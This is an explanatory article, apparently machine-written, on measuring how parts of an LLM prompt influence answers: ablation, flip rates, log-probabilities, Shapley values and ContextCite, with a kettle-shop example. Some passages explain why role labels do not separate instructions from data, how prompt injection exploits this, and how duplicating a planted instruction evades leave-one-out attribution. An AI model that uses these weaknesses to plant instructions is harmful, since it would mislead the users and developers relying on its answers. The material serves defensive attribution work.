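# How the parts of a prompt influence a language model's answer, and how that influence is measured and steered

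## Prompts, their parts and what counts as influence

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text it receives is the prompt. In most applications, software assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, worked examples, documents from a database, the output of other programs and directions about the form of the answer. Any of these parts can change the answer, some far more than others. A developer looking for the cause of a bad reply needs to know which part was responsible, and so does a security team that suspects a stray sentence on a web page determined the answer. Both need a definition of what it means for a part to contribute to an answer, and then a way to measure how much each part contributed.

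A shop that sells kettles might run its support assistant on this (invented) prompt:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System message | You are the support assistant of a kettle shop. Answer politely and follow the returns policy. |
| Policy document | Customers may return an unused kettle for a refund within 30 days of delivery. Refunds go to the card that paid for the order. |
| Example | When a customer asked about returning a used kettle, the right reply was: "No, the shop takes back only unused kettles." |
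| Tool result | Order 5127: one kettle, delivered 41 days ago. |
| User request | My kettle is still in its box. Can I send it back for a refund? |
| Format instruction | Begin with "Yes" or "No" and give the reason in one sentence. |

Suppose the assistant answers: "No, the 30 days for a refund have passed."

Each row is a prompt component, a stretch of the prompt treated as a unit. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions. The tool result comes from outside, here from an order database, and is what security researchers call untrusted text, which the model should use as information but not obey. *PROMPTPRISM* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a prompt as an ordered list of pairs, each made of a role (system, user, assistant, tools) and some content. It then sorts the content by function into instructions, reference material, output constraints, tool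 descriptions and the user's request. Text with the same function can appear under different roles. The format instruction above would do the same job at the end of the system message or the customer's message, but its role and position would differ, and both matter.

### One sequence of tokens

Software joins all the parts of the prompt into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a single changed answer after a prompt change is only weak evidence that the change caused it.

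The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, add up to −1.02, which is the logarithm of 0.36. A drop of 0.69 in log-probability means the answer is half as likely as before.

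Inside the model, information moves between tokens through attention heads, of which every layer has several. At each position a head computes:

head output = sum over earlier positions of attention weight × value vector

"Earlier" here includes the position itself. The attention weights are shares that add up to one, and the value vector is a list of numbers that holds the information an earlier position contributes. The formula has no term for who wrote a token. When the model is about to produce "No", one head might give a large weight to "41" in the tool result and another to "30" in the policy, and later layers combine the two.

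### Why role labels are not barriers

Chat software shows separate messages from separate senders. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that the chat is still one token sequence, in which special control tokens mark where a system, user or assistant message begins. These tokens differ between models, even between two models tuned from the same base, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. A role label works because the model learned in training what tends to follow it. Nothing in the architecture keeps the text of a tool result out of the computation that picks the next word.

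Model developers train models to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes levels of authority for instructions from the company, developers and users, with the higher level prevailing in a conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool messages. It adds that whether a message counts as an instruction or as data depends on the conversation. The same fetched email can be data in one conversation and a request to share project details in another. In prompt injection, someone exploits this ambiguity by planting an instruction in text the model reads.

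Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested how well a model learns the convention. They fine-tuned a small 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. When they swapped the contents of the two roles, the outputs stayed largely the same, so the model had learned which kinds of task count as instructions and made little use of the role. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model relied on a different shortcut, giving priority to whatever was closest to the start of the text. Putting a few harmless general sentences before the key instruction cut its success on a password-checking test from 100% to below 50%.

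Newer and larger models have not outgrown this. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, ran 14 open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters on conflicting instructions, and moved identical text between positions, chat roles and written labels. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, a policy that came first in the system-level message won 63% and 76% of its conflicts with later lines, counting only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. On every Qwen model it lost most of them. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the same policy did worse in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, in all 14 models. (The chat formats also put the tool definitions into the system-level message, so the experiment cannot tell the role from its neighbours.)

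Labels do influence a model's answer, though not always in the way their designers intended. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and repeated it verbatim as a user message, a tool response or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective label raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points. Some of that increase comes from repeating the claim in a separately marked copy, whatever the label. Chen and colleagues tested copies with brackets but no role on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and they attribute the increase to the boundary and the role tag together.

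### Influence as a counterfactual

The influence of a component is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or replaces that component and keeps everything else the same. Researchers call this removal or replacement an ablation. A claim about influence is therefore a claim about how the model would have answered a different prompt. Researchers can check it by running that prompt, whereas similar claims about people are hard to check. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varies only the instruction and keeps the test item, model, sampling procedure and output format the same.

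The definition yields no number until somebody settles which output to look at, which component to vary, what to put in its place and how to score the change. These choices can look like technicalities, yet each of them can reorder the parts of the kettle prompt. Start with the score. The figures below are made up, and they assume that the assistant refuses the refund every time when the prompt is complete:

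| Removed part | Drop in log-probability of the exact answer | New answers that no longer refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Format instruction | 5.0 | 1 of 100 |
| Tool result | 4.0 | 80 of 100 |
| Policy document | 3.0 | 30 of 100 |
| Example | 0.5 | 0 of 100 |

Without the format instruction, the assistant would open with an apology, which makes the exact wording of the baseline answer about 150 times less likely, but the customer would still get a refusal. The format instruction therefore ranks first in the left-hand column and near the bottom of the right-hand one, and both rankings are correct. The right-hand column gives the flip rate, which is the share of sampled answers that reach a different decision from the baseline answer.

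Flip rates need enough samples to be reliable. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) draws several completions from each of two prompts, the original and an edited one, and records a flip when the most common result changes. In one case, the edit asked for three helper variables named after loop keywords. Two of five programs contained an explicit loop before the edit and all five did afterwards, which counts as a flip. But if the edit had no effect and the seven programs with loops were divided at random between the two groups, all five edited programs would contain a loop about one time in twelve. The evidence is much stronger in another case, where a short misleading statement in a school arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

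The influence of each part of a prompt also depends on which part of the answer is scored. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing answers back to passages in the prompt, scores either the whole answer or one selected statement. When it scores a statement, it keeps the earlier part of the answer in place. For the word "No" in the kettle answer, the tool result probably matters most. For the number "30" a few words later, it is surely the policy, since "No" is already written and only the length of the period remains to be determined. This applies generally to text that a model writes token by token, because early words pass the prompt's influence on to later ones. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) examines this effect for the prompt's language. In the small model Pythia-160m, the direct trace of that language faded with distance when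 the experiment kept the preceding text identical. When the model wrote freely, the language tended to persist because every new token followed text already written in it.

The size of the components also affects their scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences but allow documents, paragraphs or single words. The policy as a whole ranks third in the left-hand column above. If it were split into sentences, the first would probably keep nearly all of the policy's score, while the one about payment cards would drop to the bottom of the list.

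The choice of what replaces the component may be the least obvious of the four. Deleting the tool result might make the assistant ask for the delivery date. Changing it to "12 days ago" should change the answer to yes, while changing it to "45 days ago" should have no effect. Deleting the policy flipped only 30 answers in the invented table, because a model without it can still guess that a shop's return period is about a month. Replacing "30 days" with "60 days" should flip nearly every answer, which would rank the policy above the deleted tool result. Deletion also moves all the later text closer to the start. Wang and colleagues found that distance from the start matters by itself, since their model gradually stopped following the system text when they shifted only its position numbers and left the words alone. A neutral placeholder of the same length avoids the shift but adds new words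 to the prompt.

### What influence is not

A source can support an answer without having caused it. If a customer asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and a product leaflet in the prompt gives 100 degrees Celsius, the leaflet supports the answer. But the model would very likely have given the same answer without the leaflet, and if so, the leaflet's influence is close to zero. A source can also cause an answer that it doesn't support. If the assistant misreads "41 days" in a tool result as "14 days" and grants the refund, the tool result caused that answer, but nothing in the prompt supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the supporting kind of attribution corroborative and the causing kind contributive. They point out that a search for support may find nothing in just the cases where a developer most needs to find the cause. Kim and colleagues separate the two in their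 question-answering test by scoring the final answer and the model's choice of supporting facts separately, then multiplying the scores, so a model that answers correctly but picks entirely the wrong facts scores zero.

A part of the prompt can receive heavy attention and still have little influence on the answer. In the formula above, the weight multiplies a value vector, so a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6. Later layers can also cancel what one head adds. Researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain an output, but only an ablation shows what the output would have been otherwise.

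Judging influence by similar wording can also mislead. The example in the kettle prompt contains a reply that opens with the same two words as the assistant's answer, so a program that looks for overlapping text would pick it out. But in the invented table, removing the example changed no decision. The tool result determined the decision, even though the only word it shares with the answer is "days".

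### Edits that change the meaning and edits that keep it

Changing "30 days" to "60 days" alters what the shop has promised, so a good assistant should change its answer. It should decide as before if "within 30 days of delivery" becomes "up to 30 days after delivery", because the meaning is the same. A high flip rate is therefore desirable after the first edit but a fault after the second, even though it is measured the same way. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for answer changes that follow a rewording with the same meaning. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that a model works well, since a model that ignored the policy entirely would have none.

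Whether an edit changes the answer is a separate question from whether it changes the meaning. Zeng and colleagues have an auxiliary model propose edits meant to either flip or preserve the target model's answer, check each edit by sampling, and send failures back for revision. An edit that preserves the answer can still change the meaning, as "45 days ago" does in the kettle prompt, and the main concern is that an edit can flip the answer without changing the meaning. It also isn't always clear whether an edit changes the meaning. Swapping the order of two instructions seems to preserve it, but Laddha and colleagues found that when two lines in one message contradict each other, between 72% and 95% of the replies that follow either line follow the first.

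Rewording a prompt can have little effect on a benchmark score. In *RegioZH* (2026), a test of how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, two paraphrases of each prompt template changed accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.87 points on average and at most 1.5, and the ranking of the five models stayed the same. But individual answers can change even when the score does not, as when ten go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right.

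## Measuring one part at a time by removing it

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove one part of the prompt at a time, keeping the others in place, and see how the answer changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out. It needs no access to the model's internals and has six steps.

1. Split the prompt into parts. A person can do this by hand or leave it to another model. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide each prompt into three pieces of information.
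2. Fix the output to be explained, such as a yes or no, a final number or one sentence of the answer, along with a rule for reading it off the text.
3. Run the complete prompt several times to get a baseline.
4. Remove one part and leave everything else as it was.
5. Score the output again by the same rule.
6. Compare the change with the variation among the baseline runs, then put the part back and go on to the next one.

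The scores mean little without step 6, because sampling alone can change an answer, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, doesn't reliably remove this variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs on identical prompts at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%, even though the software should always take the most probable token at that setting. Some models, including GPT-5 according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), don't offer a temperature setting at all.

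### Flip rates and log-probabilities

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) measures the effect of an ablation as a distance between the outputs with and without the part. Which distance a developer can use depends on what the model returns. If it returns only text, as many closed models do, developers usually use the flip rate. Zeng and colleagues draw K answers each from the full prompt and the shortened prompt, pair every answer from one with every answer from the other, and take the share of the K² pairs that disagree. When the full prompt always gives the same answer, the flip rate is the share of answers from the shortened prompt that differ from it.

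Comparing answers in pairs can be misleading when the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Suppose the full prompt yields "No" 80% of the time and "Yes" 20% of the time. Two runs of that prompt disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, so an ablation with a flip rate of 32% may have had no effect. An ablation that made the model answer "No" every time would have a flip rate of 20%, lower than if nothing had been removed. When the baseline varies, it is safer to compare the share of "No" answers under the two prompts.

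For the many answers that are free text with no single decision to compare, Rauba and colleagues use a similarity score. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate two sets of similarities, one among the baseline answers and one between the baseline answers and the new ones. If the edit did nothing, the two sets should look alike. To test whether a gap between them could be due to chance, they shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often this produces a gap as large. The shuffling needs no further calls to the model. But the test can only find differences that affect the similarity score, and an embedding may well place "you will get a refund" close to "you will not get a refund".

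Where the model's probabilities are available, there is a finer score. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, note that they are easy to get from a model running locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The developer stores one baseline answer and computes how probable that same answer is under each prompt, without generating anything new. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a chosen stretch of the answer in this way, and the influence of a part is the difference between two log-probabilities:

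influence of a part = log P(stretch | full prompt, earlier answer) − log P(stretch | prompt without the part, earlier answer)

For example, a three-token answer might have token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If removing a part of the prompt lowers the second to 0.2 without changing the others, the answer's log-probability falls by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which makes the answer a quarter as likely. The token probabilities also show which tokens the part affected, in this case only the second.

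Log-probabilities show changes that a flip rate can miss. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85. "Yes" is still the model's top choice, so comparing only top choices shows no flip. Random sampling can detect the drop, but it takes about 140 samples from each prompt to have an 80% chance of doing so.

Even these scores vary slightly between identical runs. Shilpika and colleagues trace this to rounding, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and the rounded sum depends on the order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The model's predictions are uncertain in that middle range, so it makes sense to compute the baseline score a few times as well.

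### A jigsaw puzzle with three parts

One of Zeng and colleagues' examples shows how the procedure works and how easy the result is to misread. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a problem about Kalinda and her mother, who are putting together a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. The question is how many hours they need, and the prompt ends with an instruction to give a smaller number even if the calculation suggests otherwise. Together they place 6 pieces a minute, so they finish in 1 hour. All five baseline answers were 1, so the model ignored the final instruction every time.

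| Removed part | Five answers | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| Request for a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 0% to 43% |

(The intervals come from a standard formula, explained below, and not from Zeng and colleagues.)

Without the request for hours, the model usually stopped at the number of minutes, as expected. The first row is strange, because nobody can solve the puzzle without its size and the working speeds, yet removing them changed only one answer in five. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model, with no arithmetic left to do, guessed a small, generic number of hours, which happened to be correct. Leave-one-out compares only outputs, so it can't distinguish a calculated 1 from a guessed one.

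A low score therefore doesn't show that the model made no use of a part. It shows that the model would have given the same answer without it, which is a different claim. If the puzzle had taken five hours, the same removal would probably have flipped almost every answer, since few guesses would land on 5. Changing the size to 720 pieces would be a better test of the original puzzle, because a model that calculates should then answer 2. (Opus 4.7's own guess about which part mattered most was the request for a smaller number, the one part whose removal changed nothing.)

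### How many samples a flip rate needs

Five answers are very few. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed share p among n samples reasonably well. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

One flip in five means p = 0.2 and n = 5, and the formula becomes (0.584 ± 0.520)/1.768, or about 4% to 62%. So the size and speeds might flip the answer almost never, or more often than not. The interval shrinks slowly as samples accumulate:

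| Flips | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 80 of 400 | 20% | 16% to 24% |

Small samples can reveal a very large effect. If the request for hours had no influence, randomly dividing the ten answers into five for the full prompt and five for the shortened one would put all the 1s in the full-prompt group only once in 252 tries on average. For the size and speeds, only one of the ten answers is unusual, and it would land in the shortened-prompt group half the time by chance. These results don't justify ranking that part above the request for a smaller number.

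The number of samples needed depends on the question. Twenty are usually enough to find the one part that determines the answer. Estimating a flip rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100, and to within 5 points about 400. Distinguishing a flip rate of 20% from a background rate of 5% takes roughly 75 samples from each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 samples for each ablation and 100 for the baseline, a prompt with ten parts needs 1,100 runs.

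Zeng and colleagues mostly used far fewer samples. In their comparison of 18 models, they drew one answer per prompt to limit the cost, and when several parts tied, they accepted any of them as the most influential. This is defensible for an average over hundreds of prompts, because much of the noise cancels out. The overall score of Llama-3.1-8B barely changed when they varied the number of samples. But one answer gives very little information about any single prompt. In another of their examples, a formatting instruction counts as the most influential of three additions because it caused one reply in five to become a refusal, while the other two additions caused no refusals.

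### What to put in the gap

So far "removing" has meant deleting, but there are other options, and each measures something slightly different. For the returns policy in the kettle prompt they would look like this:

| Replacement | What stands in place of the policy | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Would the answer be the same if the policy were absent? |
| Neutral filler | A row of mask tokens of the same length | The same, with all later text in its old position |
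| Paraphrase | "Unused kettles can come back for a refund up to 30 days after delivery." | Does the wording matter when the content stays? |
| Plausible alternatives | The same rule with 14, 60 or 90 days | Does it matter that the policy has this content and not another? |

Deletion is the right test for a developer who is thinking of dropping a part of the prompt, since the model would then receive exactly the shortened prompt. It is a less clean measure of the effect of content alone because it also shifts the later text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out that deletion can also change how the neighbouring text is divided into tokens. The method in that paper leaves the text unchanged and blocks attention to the chosen tokens. This keeps every token in its position but requires control over the model's internals. The block also has to apply while the model processes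 the prompt, or later positions will already contain information from the blocked tokens.

Replacing part of a prompt with a filler needs no such access, but the filler has to be neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) turns "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and argues that this removes the word's meaning without creating unnatural input. That is hard to be sure of if the model was trained on text that rarely contained mask tokens. *DeltaTrace* uses the end-of-text token as filler, which has a meaning of its own. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small substitutions can make a prompt unlike the text the model was trained on, in which case part of the measured effect comes from the unusual input.

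A paraphrase keeps the prompt's content, so it can't measure that content's influence, but it is a useful control because it shows how sensitive the model is to rewording. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer flipped in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each prompt, 14.1% of the answers flipped, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without this control, the first result would look like bias. Gender may still have had an effect, but the flip rate gives no evidence of one beyond the model's general sensitivity to edits.

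A fair control should change the prompt about as much as the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model write paraphrases that change a similar fraction of the tokens. They also tried putting a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt. When they reanalyzed an earlier medical study with such controls, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The same method still detected a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies, so the controls don't erase every finding. For leave-one-out, this suggests a second comparison in step 6, between the effect of removing a part and the effect of rewording it.

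Replacing a part with a realistic alternative keeps the prompt natural. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recommends this method for Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining models. The paper's example is a sentence about a lawyer called Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, with the city replaced by Seattle and the state by Washington. The resulting score measures the effect of Palm Coast relative to Seattle, so another replacement city might give a different score. Captum can therefore also draw replacements from a distribution, such as common first names in place of "Dave".

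### Averaging over every possible token

Shilpika and colleagues take this averaging as far as it goes. They leave the position of a prompt token in place, treat its value as unknown, and define the token's score as:

score = log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The model can't supply the lower probability directly, because there is no way to enter "some token or other" in the middle of a prompt. But the probability is an average over everything that could stand there:

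P(answer | token unknown) = sum over all tokens v of P(answer | prompt with v in the gap) × P(v | rest of the prompt)

The model can compute the first factor by reading the prompt with v inserted. The second is again a problem, because the rest of the prompt includes text after the gap, and the model only predicts forwards. Bayes' rule turns it into forward predictions:

P(v | rest of the prompt) is proportional to P(v | text before the gap) × P(text after the gap | text before the gap, v)

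Dividing by the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary makes the weights add up to one.

In an invented example, only 41 or 12 can fill the gap in "delivered … days ago", and the text before the gap gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The text after the gap is twice as likely following 41, so multiplying each probability by this relative likelihood gives 0.4 and 0.8, or weights of 1/3 and 2/3. If the refusal has probability 0.6 with 41 and 0.03 with 12, the weighted average is 0.6/3 + 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.22, and the score is log(0.6/0.22) = 1.0. Replacing 41 with 12 instead of averaging would give log(0.6/0.03) = 3.0.

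Because the average includes the original token, the score can't exceed the logarithm of one divided by that token's weight, which is log 3 = 1.1 here. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% certain, its score can't exceed 0.01, however strongly the answer depends on it. A low score may therefore mean that a token is irrelevant or that the rest of the prompt makes it easy to predict.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven prompts and eight small models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Except in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the context nearly determined most tokens with scores near zero. When they replaced high-scoring tokens with likely alternatives, the responses varied more. Scores can be negative, which means the model's answer would be more likely with other tokens in the gap.

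The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked for the launch date. The reply contained the right year but was garbled. Because the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, they changed the label to "Sentence". The model then began with "The answer is 1997", though it went on to comment on the grammar. The nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well. The researchers suspect that the original label was unusual in the training data, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the data.

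On four tests of how well scores predict the effects of ablation, the method did better than five others or came close in most cases. The tests used only seven prompts, so this is weak evidence for preferring it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the sum runs over the entire vocabulary for every prompt token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 60-token prompt requires 3 million substitutions. Shilpika and colleagues suggest keeping only the most probable substitutions. The exact sum is impractical for a sentence or a document, because even two adjacent tokens have 2.5 billion possible combinations. For these larger parts, a developer can write or generate a few realistic alternatives and average over them.

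### How removal misleads

Deleting too small a piece can break the grammar or change the sentence's meaning, which is harder to notice. Without the number, "within 30 days of delivery" becomes "within days of delivery", which sounds like a stricter rule. The assistant would still refuse the refund for the 41-day-old order, so the number would seem to have no influence. Miglani and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" may produce the name of a city that doesn't exist in Florida. They advise using whole words, phrases or sentences as units, and changing closely linked units together, such as a city and its state.

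Removing a part can also change the task. In the jigsaw example, the request for hours had the highest flip rate, but 60 minutes and 1 hour are the same length of time. To find out what determines the calculation, a developer would have to convert all the answers to minutes before comparing them, and four of the five flips would disappear. In the extreme case, deleting the user's request will change almost every answer, but this shows only that the model needs a question.

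The last problem is that parts can share influence. If the kettle prompt states the 30-day limit in both the policy and the system message, deleting either copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. An attacker who plants the same instruction on two web pages could benefit from this. A part can also have an effect only after another part is removed. In the jigsaw example, the request for a smaller number did nothing in the full prompt, but once the request for hours was removed, one of the five answers was 30 instead of 60, apparently in response to it. Finding such effects requires ablating several parts at once, which is also the basis of Shapley values.

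## Separating the effects of parts that work together

Suppose that a prompt contains two documents, A and B, and that the probability of the right answer depends on which of them the model receives. The documents may be interchangeable, so that either one supplies the fact the question asks for. Or they may be complementary, like the returns policy and the delivery date in the kettle prompt, where the model needs both. In invented numbers:

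| Documents in the prompt | Probability if interchangeable | Probability if complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Leave-one-out starts from the bottom row and removes one document at a time. If the documents are interchangeable, the probability stays at 0.9 and both get a score of 0, even though removing both would lower it sharply. If they are complementary, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.8. The two scores then add up to 1.6, twice the effect of removing both.

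Shapley values avoid both problems. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Applied to a prompt, the method starts with all the parts missing, adds them one at a time, and records how much each raises the score. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With interchangeable documents, the first one added raises the score by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. With complementary documents, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.8, so each again gets 0.4.

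For n parts, the average becomes a weighted sum over every set T of the other parts, where t is the number of parts in T:

Shapley value of part i = sum over T of [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [score(T and i) − score(T)]

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses this formula to divide the value of a summary among its source documents. The formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The Shapley values add up to the total effect, parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a part that never changes the output score gets zero. The fourth condition, linearity, means that if the output score is the sum of two other scores, each part's Shapley value is the sum of its values for those two scores. Duplicated documents each get little credit, which the paper presents as an advantage because it rewards people for writing something new.

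Giving two documents equal Shapley values makes sense for paying their writers, but a developer looking for the cause of a wrong answer needs to know whether correcting one document is enough. It is enough if the error arises only when the model combines the two documents, but it changes nothing if both contain the same error. Each document could have a Shapley value of 0.4 in either case, so the developer can't use these values to distinguish the two.

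### What one score per part hides

The difference becomes visible when the table is written as a formula. Let a be 1 if document A is present and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for document B:

interchangeable: score = 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8ab

complementary: score = 0.1 + 0.8ab

The product ab equals 1 only when both documents are present, and its coefficient is the interaction between them. Here a negative interaction means redundancy, since the second document adds less than it would alone, and a positive one means synergy.

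Without the interaction term, the closest fit to the four rows in each case is:

interchangeable: score ≈ 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b

complementary: score ≈ −0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b

The weights are the same in both cases and equal the Shapley values. Only the intercept, the constant at the start, differs, and a list of scores leaves it out. Both formulas are wrong by 0.2 in every row, and their predictions include impossible probabilities of 1.1 and −0.1. Yet each has an R² of 0.67, meaning that it accounts for two thirds of the variation in the scores, so a respectable R² doesn't rule out complete redundancy.

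A single score can also have a misleading sign. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which methods that give one score per word rate "never" and "fails" as positive. Suppose a model rates the sentence 0.9 positive as it stands, 0.1 with only one of the two words and 0.6 with neither. The rating is then 0.6 − 0.5a − 0.5b + 1.3ab, where a and b are 1 if "never" and "fails" are present and 0 if they are absent. Adding either word first lowers the rating by 0.5, and adding it second raises the rating by 0.8. Each word's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, +0.15, even though either word is strongly negative without the other.

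Interactions seem common in ordinary text. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured how much pairs of premises contribute to a claim in 325 cases from essays. In all three small models it tested, average synergy was positive, and redundancy was 5 to 38 times as high between premises from the same essay as between premises from different essays. Retrieved documents probably overlap even more, because a search engine picks them all for the same question.

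### Fitting a simple model to random ablations

Exact Shapley values need a score for every combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) considers the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. The usual alternative is to try a random sample of combinations and fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the score from which parts are present. LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers, already worked this way. In 2024 Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to text in prompts with ContextCite:

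1. Generate an answer from the complete prompt, choose the statement to explain and split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw random ablations in which each sentence has an even chance of staying or going.
3. Compute the probability of the original statement under each ablation.
4. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sentences present, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
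6. Read the weights as the sentences' scores.

Step 4 converts probabilities to logits because a linear formula can produce values below 0 or above 1, which aren't valid probabilities. Logits can take any value. A probability of 0.1 becomes −2.2, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 2.2. The penalty in step 5, known as lasso, sets small weights to exactly zero. In one example, ContextCite used only 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences. That would normally be far too few to determine 98 weights, but it can work if most of the weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this to be typical in summaries and question answering, where only a handful of sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

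The conversion to logits affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.5 with neither document, 0.9 with either and 0.988 with both. In probabilities, the second document adds only 0.088 after the first has added 0.4, so they look redundant. In logits each adds 2.2, and there is no interaction at all. A claim that two parts interact is therefore incomplete without the scale of the score. (The interchangeable documents above are redundant on either scale, because the second adds exactly nothing.)

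Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that need several documents, and news stories to summarize. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more ablations could improve it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Giving Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest improved both its judgments of whether its own answers were correct and its answers on a second attempt. ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has planted in the context.

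ContextCite's main limitation is its linear formula. Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim only that the formula is often faithful, and their 98-sentence example suits it because the effects of the two important sentences add up. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers back through long contexts, reports sub-optimal results for ContextCite on such contexts.

Heavily repeated text is a harder case. If ten documents all state the needed fact, removing one of them matters only when the other nine are also missing. If each document is equally likely to be kept or removed, this happens in about one of every 512 ablations. Each document's linear weight, measured in probabilities, is then about 0.8/512 = 0.002, and the lasso penalty would almost certainly set it to zero. The Shapley value is 0.8/10 = 0.08, because it gives small combinations much more weight. An unpenalized linear fit under uniform sampling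 instead estimates the Banzhaf value, which averages over all combinations equally. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise treats repeated instructions as a typical failure case for methods that score each part separately. Developers can reduce the problem by grouping near-identical passages and ablating them together.

### Two tests of the scores

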